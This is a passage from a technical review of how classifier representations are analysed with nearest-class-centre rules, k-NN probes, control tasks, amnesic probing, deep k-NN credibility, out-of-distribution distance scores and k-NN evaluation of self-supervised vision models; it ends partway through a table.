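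### Class averages at intermediate layers

The nearest-class-centre rule gives another way to follow the decision. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measured how often the class with the closest average at each layer differs from the network's final label. They tested ResNets on five image datasets and BERT on four two-class language tasks. The mismatch generally fell from layer to layer, on both training and test data, and kept falling with further training after the networks had fitted their training labels.

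They then penalised the distance between each intermediate representation and the average for its class, which reduced the mismatch at almost every layer. Final test accuracy rose from 54.11% to 56.65% on STL-10, but only from 99.61% to 99.69% on MNIST.

How early the nearest class average matches the network's label depends on the task. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, trained VGG11, ResNet18 and a six-layer perceptron on five datasets. On MNIST and SVHN, the two matched for all training images well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, they did so only in the final layers. On most datasets, the spread within each class shrank in the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between the class averages kept widening to the end.

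Parker and colleagues used only training images, which the networks classified correctly by the end of training. Any prediction that matched the network's label therefore also matched the true label, so their results cannot show whether the class averages in the early layers would reproduce the network's mistakes on new images.

### A sudden change in the neighbours

An image's nearest neighbours can change abruptly across layers, although linear probes suggest gradual progress. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, followed 90,000 images from 300 ImageNet classes through ResNet152 and measured the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its class.

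| Layer | Neighbours of the same class |
|---|---|
| 142 | 10% |
| 145 | 20% |
| 148 | 50% |
| 151 | 70% |
| 153 (output) | 83% |

In the same network, the accuracy of a linear probe rose at a nearly constant rate through the layers. A flat boundary could therefore separate many of the classes long before layer 142, although images of the same class did not yet lie close together.

A neighbour vote could improve earlier than the table suggests. With 300 classes, a random neighbour has only a 0.3% chance of belonging to the right one. If three of the 30 neighbours share the image's class and the other 27 each come from a different class, those three win the vote.

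A few images also distort the neighbourhoods in the middle of the network. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The most frequent neighbours were mostly simple pictures, such as blobs on a plain background. A k-NN probe at such a layer will do badly even if the layer holds plenty of information about the class, so a high prediction depth does not necessarily mean that earlier layers lacked this information.

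Doimo also looked for clusters without using the labels. The method estimates the density of points around each image and picks out the images where density peaks. It links every other image to its nearest neighbour of higher density, so that each chain of links ends at a peak. If the dip between two peaks is too shallow to be statistically reliable, the method merges them.

At the input, this procedure found two main peaks, which roughly divided the light images from the dark ones. By layer 34 there was only one. By layer 97 two large peaks had formed, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. They still held 97% of the images at layer 142. They then broke up into smaller groups, such as insects and four-wheeled vehicles, and later into roughly one peak per class. The split into animals and artefacts was loose, since its adjusted Rand index (0 for random groupings, 1 for a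 perfect match) never rose above 0.22 before the peaks broke up.

AlexNet and VGG19 also formed their peaks close to the output. The Vision Transformer formed them more gradually, starting around the middle of the network, so not all deep classifiers show the sudden change.

### Control tasks

The main objection to all these measurements is that the network may not use the information a probe extracts from a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats probe accuracy as correlational evidence, because a layer can contain information that later layers never access. The objection also applies to prediction depth, since the network may still need the later layers even if the nearest-neighbour vote stays the same from layer 4 onwards. It is weakest for a linear probe at the penultimate layer, where the network itself applies a linear classifier.

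A trained probe might also have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the features. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

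| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost any tags. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise the word's tag.

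A k-NN probe has no weights to train, but it could still fail this test. If the vectors for different uses of a word lie close together, most neighbours of a new use will have that word's random tag, and the probe will predict that tag.

Some researchers prefer the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates what a layer contains, and they dispute the test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

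The control-task test gave a misleading result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the features. A probe then gets a worse score if it needs many examples or a complicated rule.

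### Removal tests

Unlike control tasks, which address memorisation by the probe, removing a property from the representations can in principle show whether the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's representations, then projected out the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common value. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, using the removal of the same number of random directions as a control.

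Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This version of the task was easy because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
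| Named entity | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can extract but the rest of the network does not need. The probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, but six are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

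The large effects at the top of the table are less certain. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of the 768 directions in the space to remove the grammatical relations, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. Mean projection removes only the direction between the average representation of each class and the average of the rest. LEACE also makes a single targeted projection, and it provably leaves no linear information about the property. Each cell below gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

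| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, rerun | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.6% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

In the rerun, the original method failed its own control for two of the three properties, because random removal did more damage. The newer methods passed the control for all three, so BERT appears to use these properties. But removing grammatical relations now lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of about 85. All three methods target linear information, so they could understate the role of a property that later layers extract nonlinearly.

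### Probe capacity in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, report that some argue for minimal probes and others for the most expressive ones. They compromise by starting with a linear probe and reporting the gain from wider nonlinear ones.

Changing a probe's capacity does not always help. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) probed small models for how deeply the brackets in a sequence were nested. On sequences longer or more deeply nested than those in training, every setting of the probe did worse than always guessing the average depth.

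Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to judge a score by what was achievable. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already give, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The useful quantity is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less to find, not because the representation failed. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, while the share of the range between them that the probe recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results.

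*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) combined probes with interventions. It split a model's activations into features and compared those that a probe relied on with those that affected the model's output. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed the output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe used. A probe can therefore find features that affect the output, but its weights alone do not distinguish them from the others it uses.

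A probe can also fail to show where the important step happens. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe on the full representation succeeded at every layer, although interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the single direction used in the interventions was perfectly accurate at layer 5, but it also worked across layers 0 to 15.

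## Distance to the training data as a check on a prediction

Baldock and colleagues found that networks make more mistakes on images whose neighbours settle on the network's label only in the late layers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had already used disagreement across layers to check individual predictions. Their method works on an ordinary trained network without changing its weights.

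### From neighbour counts to credibility

The method stores the representation of every training example at every layer. For a new input x, it finds the k training examples closest to x at each layer, by cosine similarity, and collects their labels. It then computes a nonconformity score for each candidate label j:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

A low score means that the training data support j. What counts as low depends on the task, so the method also scores a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Each calibration example gets the score for its true label. The p-value of j is the share of calibration examples that score at least as high as x does:

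p(x, j) = (number of calibration examples with a score of α(x, j) or more) / (size of the calibration set)

The prediction is the label with the largest p-value, and its credibility is that p-value. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value. A prediction therefore has high confidence but low credibility when every label has a small p-value.

Suppose a network has three layers and we use k = 5, which gives each photograph 15 neighbours. The calibration set has 100 photographs of cats, dogs and horses. Of these, 45 score 1 or more, four score 6 or more, one scores 11 or more and none reaches 13. Photograph A has 14 cats and one dog among its neighbours. Photograph B has two cats, two dogs and a horse at the first layer, three cats, a dog and a horse at the second, and four cats and a dog at the third.

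| Candidate label | Score for A | p-value for A | Score for B | p-value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Dog | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Horse | 15 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The method labels both photographs as cats, with a confidence of 1.00 for A and 0.99 for B. Their credibilities are 0.45 and 0.04. Only four of the 100 calibration photographs had as little support for their true label as B has for "cat".

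If a new input comes from the same source as the calibration set, the p-value of its true label will be below 0.05 at most about 5% of the time. Credibility is at least as large as that p-value, so a rule that rejects inputs with a credibility below 0.05 should reject at most about 5% of such inputs. This does not make credibility the probability that the prediction is right, and it does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the rule accepts, which only experiments can measure.

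### Letters shown to a digit classifier

Papernot and McDaniel tested convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and a 43-class set of traffic signs. They used k = 75 and calibration sets of 750 images, or 850 for the traffic signs. Replacing the network's label with the method's prediction hardly changed the accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

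They then showed the digit networks images of kinds absent from the training data, and compared the credibility with the largest softmax probability.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters from A to J | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
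| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 33% | 18% |

Low values are better here, but the two columns are on different scales. On ordinary test images, the softmax probability was almost always above 80%, while credibility was often much lower, especially on SVHN. The letters had a mean softmax probability of 33%, so at most 41% of them can have reached 80%, which means the softmax probability also separates many letters from digits. A fairer test would set a threshold for each measure so that both reject the same share of ordinary images, and then count the unfamiliar images that each accepts.

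Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to find errors in the data. They looked for test images with high credibility for a label other than the recorded one. Several had wrong or ambiguous labels, such as an MNIST 4 recorded as a 9.

Papernot and McDaniel also claimed that their check resists deliberately altered inputs, but later researchers found that an attacker can defeat it. Papernot and McDaniel also showed the neighbours as explanations for predictions, and others applied the method to text.

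Credibility depends on the neighbours' labels but not on how far away the neighbours are. In the first arrangement of cats and dogs, the nearest neighbours of the distant image at (30, 2) are all dogs, so "dog" has a nonconformity score of zero at that layer. If its neighbours at the other layers are also all dogs, the image gets a credibility of 1. Detecting such an image requires measuring its distance to the training data.

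### Ellipsoids or neighbours

The best-known distance score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance from a representation h to the average μ(c) of each class:

d(h, c) = (h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

score = −(smallest d(h, c) over the classes)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features around their own class averages, pooled over all classes. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where the features normally vary a lot. A detector flags an input as out-of-distribution if its score falls below a threshold.

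The score assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution, shaped like an ellipsoid and densest at its centre, and that all the ellipsoids have the same shape and orientation. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by linking it to softmax. If it holds, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class and cancels when we compare classes. The remaining terms are linear in h, so the class probabilities take the form of a softmax layer. But a softmax layer can be applied to features with any distribution, so a network's use of softmax doesn't imply that the assumption holds.

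Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided the assumption by using the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

r(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖, with z(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector, also rescaled to length one. A large r(x) marks the input as new. The classes can have any shape, although the method still assumes that new inputs land away from the training data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) places the two methods at opposite ends of a range, from compact descriptions of the training data to purely local ones.

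The first arrangement of cats and dogs shows the difference. Its Σ has a variance of 2.25 along the first coordinate and 0.75 along the second, with no covariance. The table gives the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class average, and the distance to the nearest training point with and without rescaling.

| Point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour | Nearest neighbour, rescaled to length one |
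|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 2) | 2.15 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| (7, 2) | 0 | 2.24 | 0.04 |
| (30, 2) | 235 | 21.0 | 0.04 |
| Highest for any training point | 3.11 | 2.00 | 0.12 |

The point (7, 2) is the average of the dogs, so by the Mahalanobis score it is the most typical dog possible. But no training dog is within two units of it, and its nearest-neighbour distance is just above the range for training points. The point (4.2, 2) is 2.2 units from the cats' average, more than twice as far as any training cat, but its Mahalanobis score is still within the normal range because the widely spread dogs inflate the shared covariance Σ.

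After rescaling, the distance check misses the image at (30, 2), because it lies in almost the same direction as the dog at (9, 1). Rescaling leaves only an angle when there are two coordinates, but it discards a much smaller part of the information in the 512 or 2,048 features of the networks that Sun and colleagues used.

### How the rankings changed

Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test inputs pass, then report the share of new inputs that also pass, which we call the miss rate. They also report the AUROC, the chance that a random ordinary input scores as more familiar than a random new one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

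Lee and colleagues tested a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the new inputs. The miss rate was 67.5% for the softmax probability and 45.5% for the Mahalanobis score. They lowered the Mahalanobis score's miss rate to 3.6% by combining scores from several layers and slightly adjusting each image to raise its score before measuring it. But they tuned these additions on a sample that included the kind of new image they wanted to detect. When they tuned with deliberately altered ordinary images instead, the miss rate was 24.2%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, switching to the altered images raised the miss rate from 8.1% to 58.1%.

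Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five sets of new images, the miss rate was 29.2% for the k-th-neighbour distance and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five sets but missed 84% of the scenes from Places365, compared with 48% for the neighbour distance. On ImageNet, the average miss rate was 54.7% for the neighbour distance and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score.

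Rescaling the feature vectors to length one was essential to the neighbour method. In a separate ImageNet test, it cut the miss rate by 61 percentage points. Ordinary images had longer feature vectors than new ones, so without rescaling, an ordinary image could be farther from other ordinary images than a new image was.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) applied the same rescaling before computing the Mahalanobis score. They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five sets of new images. The average miss rate was 48.9% for the k-th-neighbour distance, 42.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score and 34.9% for the rescaled one. Even without rescaling, the Mahalanobis score beat the k-th-neighbour distance, reversing the ranking from Sun and colleagues, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the network.

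Müller and Hein traced the variation between networks to the Gaussian assumption. In a Swin transformer on which the Mahalanobis score did poorly, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than Gaussian classes would allow, and the spread differed between classes. The score rated images with short feature vectors as familiar, whether or not they were new. This helps explain why the detector accepted plain black images and other simple synthetic patterns. The Swin network's miss rate was at least 10% on 10 of 17 such tests, and rescaling the vectors brought it below 10% on all 17. Rescaling did not help two vision transformers whose features already fitted the assumption well.

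A variant from 2026 also uses the distances to the other classes. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that an ordinary input tends to be close to one class average and far from all the others, while a new input's distances are more even. Their score for rescaled features is

score = −(smallest d(h, c)) + a × (variance of d(h, c) over the classes)

where a sets the weight of the second term. They link the pattern to neural collapse, in which the class averages are equally far apart. The variance term therefore assumes something about how the classes are arranged, as well as about the shape of each one.

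The triangle of cars, ships and planes shows what the new term can detect. For simplicity, we use ordinary squared distance. A car at (1, 0) has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3 to the three class averages, and their variance is 2. Suppose we add a third coordinate that is zero for all the training examples. A new image at (0.5, 0, 0.87) has squared distances of 1, 2.5 and 2.5, and the variance drops to 0.5. But an image at (−1, 0, 0), in the direction midway between ships and planes, has squared distances of 4, 1 and 1, so its variance is 2, the same as the car's. The term therefore detects features that point out of the plane of the class averages, but not inputs that fall between known classes within that plane.

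Kim and Yoon compared the methods on a standard set of benchmarks. They used one network for each CIFAR dataset and averaged the results of three networks for ImageNet. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the miss rate, in per cent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 89.9 / 51.3 | 78.7 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 66.4 |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 91.8 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 78.7 | 83.4 / 63.1 |
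| Mahalanobis | 88.1 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 80.2 / 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis, rescaled | 90.8 / 49.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 87.8 / 47.4 |
| Rescaled, with the variance term | 91.1 / 45.6 | 83.8 / 68.0 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

The variance term gave the best averages of the 17 methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but most of the improvement over the original Mahalanobis score came from rescaling. On CIFAR-10, the k-th-neighbour distance had the highest AUROC, while a score computed from the logits alone had the lowest miss rate, 39.8%.

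The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of new input. On ImageNet, the variant missed 16% of nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection but 76% of images from SSB-Hard, a set of new classes that resemble the known ones.

A harder test uses labelling mistakes in ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 validation images that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. They combined eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels with 21 detectors. Scores from the Mahalanobis family had the lowest miss rate for six of the eight classifiers, but even the best combination missed 64.4% of the images. These images had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are probably harder than most new inputs.

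### When the features discard what is new

A better distance measure cannot help if the network gives new and familiar inputs the same features. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) illustrates this with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually close to zero. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors. The best classifier ignores x₂, so a network can learn features that depend only on x₁. The input (1, 1000) is far from all the training data, but such a network gives it the same features as (1, 0), and therefore the same logits and the same distance in feature space to every training example and class average.

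*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this overlap of new and familiar inputs "feature collapse". Neural collapse is a different phenomenon that concerns only the training examples. Weight decay can encourage feature collapse by shrinking coordinates that the last layer doesn't use. This shrinking also helps neighbours predict the network's label, so the same feature space can be good for predicting the output and poor for detecting new inputs.

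Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced the effect with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the planes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats, since the network had not been trained to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A k-NN vote would probably agree with the network in labelling many of these dogs as cats, and the distances to the neighbours would not reveal the error.

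Li and colleagues also looked for cases where the features of ordinary and new images differ but the distance does not reflect the difference. They took four ImageNet networks and kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ordinary images from a particular set of new ones. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, directions that helped with one set of new images could make detection worse on another, so choosing them required knowing what kind of input to expect.

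They trained a linear probe on labelled features of both kinds to measure how much information remained in them. On the harder sets, the probe could not separate the two kinds completely. A linear probe can miss groups that a neighbour search would find, as the example with four clusters of cats and dogs showed. The remaining error is therefore not a limit on every feature-based detector, although they treat it as one.

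One remedy for feature collapse, in which new inputs get the same features as familiar ones, is to change the training. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) constrains the feature space to make collapse less likely. It tests for collapse by comparing how far new and familiar inputs lie from the class averages. If the two ranges of distances do not overlap, the features cannot coincide. Overlap does not prove collapse, because two different points can be equally far from an average.

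### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect detector of new inputs would not identify errors perfectly, because a classifier can be right on new inputs. If the sign of x₁ still determines the label at (1, 1000), the classifier's answer there is as good as at (1, 0), but we cannot determine from the training data whether the sign still determines the label there.

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measured both novelty and error in networks that predict properties of materials, such as the refractive index. They held out groups such as carbides or cubic crystals as the new inputs, and tested 15 detectors in 264 combinations of task, network and held-out group. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 49.6% to 53.1%, and the 20th-neighbour distance averaged 51.2%. These networks predict numbers instead of classes, so there is no reason to expect their features to form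 the class clusters that most detectors were designed for.

Linear probes trained with labelled examples of both kinds averaged only 54.3%. They came close to 100% in some combinations, but their median was 50%. So in most cases the features lacked the information needed to tell the two kinds apart, or at least a linear probe could not extract it.

The networks made larger errors on the held-out materials in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, a detector that flagged every new material would have rejected predictions that were, on average, at least as accurate as the ordinary ones. Among the 153, the distance-based detectors tended to work better when the gap in error was larger.

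Yu and colleagues also tested using these scores to withhold predictions for the inputs that seem most unusual. They compared each detector with withholding predictions at random and with an ideal rule that withholds the worst predictions first. Distance and related scores closed on average between 14% and 37% of the gap between the random and ideal rules, depending on the detector.

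## Image features trained without labels

The networks in the earlier sections mostly learned from class labels, which might be the only reason their features cluster by class. Self-supervised training can test this because it replaces the labels with a task built from the images alone. Features still cluster by class under one common form of self-supervised training, but far less under another.

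### Matching views of one image

Instance discrimination treats every image as its own class. The training program makes several views of each image by cropping it and altering its colours, and the network is trained to recognise which views come from the same image. Many such methods also train the network to move the features of different images further apart.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, did without the pushing. Their method, DINO, uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each copy ends in a small extra network, the projection head, with 65,536 outputs and a softmax. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives the same two plus several small ones. For each pair of different crops, training minimises the cross-entropy

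−(sum of t(i) × log s(i) over the outputs i)

where t is the teacher's softmax output for one crop and s is the student's for the other. If a small crop contains only a dog's ear, the student must still match the teacher's output for most of the dog. Gradient descent changes only the student, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

A network could satisfy this loss by giving every image the same output. To prevent that, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so that no single output dominates. It also divides the scores by a small number, the temperature, so that the softmax doesn't spread its probability evenly. Averaging the weights matters too. When the teacher was a plain copy of the student, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

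The loss does not compare images of different dogs. One plausible reason they still cluster is that the network has far fewer outputs than training images. If it used its outputs evenly and assigned each ImageNet training image mainly to one, about 20 images would share each output. Those images would need something in common that cropping and recolouring don't remove, and the kind of object is a good candidate.

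### Filling in hidden patches

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained vision transformers to reconstruct images. Their method hides a random 75% of the patches in each image, typically 147 of 196. The main network, the encoder, processes only the visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's output, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the encoder processes whole images.

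View matching acts directly on distances, because its loss is low only when different views of an image get similar outputs. The masked loss compares predicted pixels with real ones and never compares two representations, so any arrangement of the features works if the decoder can rebuild the patches from it. Images of two dogs may be far apart because the features must encode each dog's fur and the grass behind it.

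DINO's loss applies to the projection head's output, but the k-NN test uses the features before the head. The head could compensate for a stretching of those features, as a classifier's final layer can, so only a test can show whether images that are close after the head are also close before it.

### The standard k-NN test

A self-supervised network makes no class decision of its own, so the neighbours have no decision to agree with. Researchers compare the neighbour vote with human labels instead. Its accuracy measures how easily a later classifier could use the features, and it cannot explain any decision. Caron and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

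1. Freeze the network and store the representation of every training image. For a vision transformer, this is the output of the CLS token, an extra vector that passes through the layers with the patches and gathers information about the whole image.
2. Compute the representation of a test image and its cosine similarity to every stored one.
3. Keep the k most similar training images and give each a vote of exp(similarity / 0.07).
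4. Add up the votes for each class and choose the class with the largest total.

Dividing each vote by the sum of all k votes gives a softmax with temperature 0.07 and does not change the winner. The low temperature strongly favours the closest images. The vote of a neighbour with a similarity of 0.80 is 24% as large as that of one at 0.90, so one cat image at 0.90 outweighs four dog images at 0.80, but not five.

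Caron and colleagues tried several values of k and found that 20 was consistently the best. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) fixes k at 10, while *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) reports the best result from five values. Picking the best k on the validation set inflates the score, because the same images are used to choose k and to measure accuracy. The effect should be small on ImageNet. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 0.2 percentage points, so choosing among a few values can add at most a few tenths of a point, though that could still decide a close comparison.

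### Three accuracies for one network

Two other common tests are a linear probe and fine-tuning, which uses the labels to train the whole network further. The masked autoencoder paper concentrates on these two. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) retrained the masked autoencoder at full length and ran both tests as well as k-NN.

They also trained a version of DINOv3 on ImageNet. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) had combined DINO's loss with a loss for predicting the features of hidden patches rather than their pixels, and added a term that spreads the features out. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The letters B, L and H stand for increasing network size, and a dash marks a missing figure. The linear result for the smallest masked autoencoder comes from a compilation in *Stare at What You See* (2022).

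| Network | k-NN | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | 76.1 | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-B | – | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-L, retrained | 50.0 | 75.2 | 85.7 |
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-H, retrained | 31.1 | 75.1 | 86.8 |
| DINOv3, ViT-L, trained on ImageNet | 82.2 | 83.4 | – |

The k-NN vote trails the linear probe by 2.1 points for DINO and 1.2 for DINOv3, both less than the 3.4 points that Jia and colleagues found for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. For the masked autoencoders, the gap is 25 points in ViT-L and 44 in ViT-H. The autoencoders' features contain much information about the class that a list of nearest neighbours would not show.

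Part of the gap may come from the two tests using different inputs. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave the k-NN vote only the CLS token, but gave the linear probe both the CLS token and the average of the patches. Adding that average raised linear accuracy by only 0.2 points for DINO's ViT-B. It could matter more for a masked autoencoder, whose loss is computed only on patches.

Longer training can move the scores in opposite directions. When the masked ViT-H was trained for 500,000 steps instead of 50,000, its k-NN accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.1%, while its linear accuracy rose from 66.4% to 75.1% and its fine-tuned accuracy from 84.6% to 86.8%. Some class information may have moved from the CLS token to the patches, but someone who looked only at k-NN accuracy would have concluded that longer training made the network worse.

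Matching views does not guarantee good neighbours either. DINO's gap between linear-classifier and k-NN accuracy was 7.8 points with a ResNet-50, against 2.5 with a small vision transformer of similar size. MoCo v2, an older view-matching method, had a gap of 8.3 points on the same transformer. In shorter training runs, removing the small crops cut DINO's k-NN accuracy from 72.8% to 67.9%.

### What fine-tuning adds

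Fine-tuned accuracy is a weaker measure of the original features, because fine-tuning changes them. Kaiming He and colleagues got 82.6% when they trained a ViT-L from random weights using only labels, and 85.9% when they fine-tuned one pretrained as a masked autoencoder. Most of the fine-tuned score therefore didn't require self-supervised training.

Linear accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy are only loosely connected. When He and colleagues increased the decoder's depth from one block to eight, linear accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%. They explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. A deeper decoder takes over that work from the encoder, which improves linear accuracy. Fine-tuned accuracy gains little because fine-tuning can retrain the encoder's last layers anyway.

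They also found that retraining only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and concluded that the features are strong but nonlinear. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, however, found that probes with one and two hidden layers scored 75.4% and 74.8% on the frozen features of the ViT-L in the table, about the same as the linear probe. These probes received only the average of the patches, whereas a transformer block processes the patches before they are averaged. The useful nonlinear information may therefore be in the separate patches, where neither these probes nor a k-NN vote on the CLS token would detect it.

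### Clusters without labels or selected images

A vote among nearest neighbours still uses their labels, but clustering can group images without them. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022) clustered images from random subsets of the ImageNet classes. DINO's features gave an accuracy of 91.3% with 50 classes and 83.1% with 200, compared with 91.2% and 82.2% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Features trained without labels can therefore form class clusters as clear as those of a supervised network.

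However, people collected ImageNet's pictures to illustrate particular classes. Many show one large object, so two crops of a picture often contain the same thing. Siméoni and colleagues tested how much the selection of images matters by training networks on different samples from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images.

| Training images | k-NN | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 80.1% | 84.8% |
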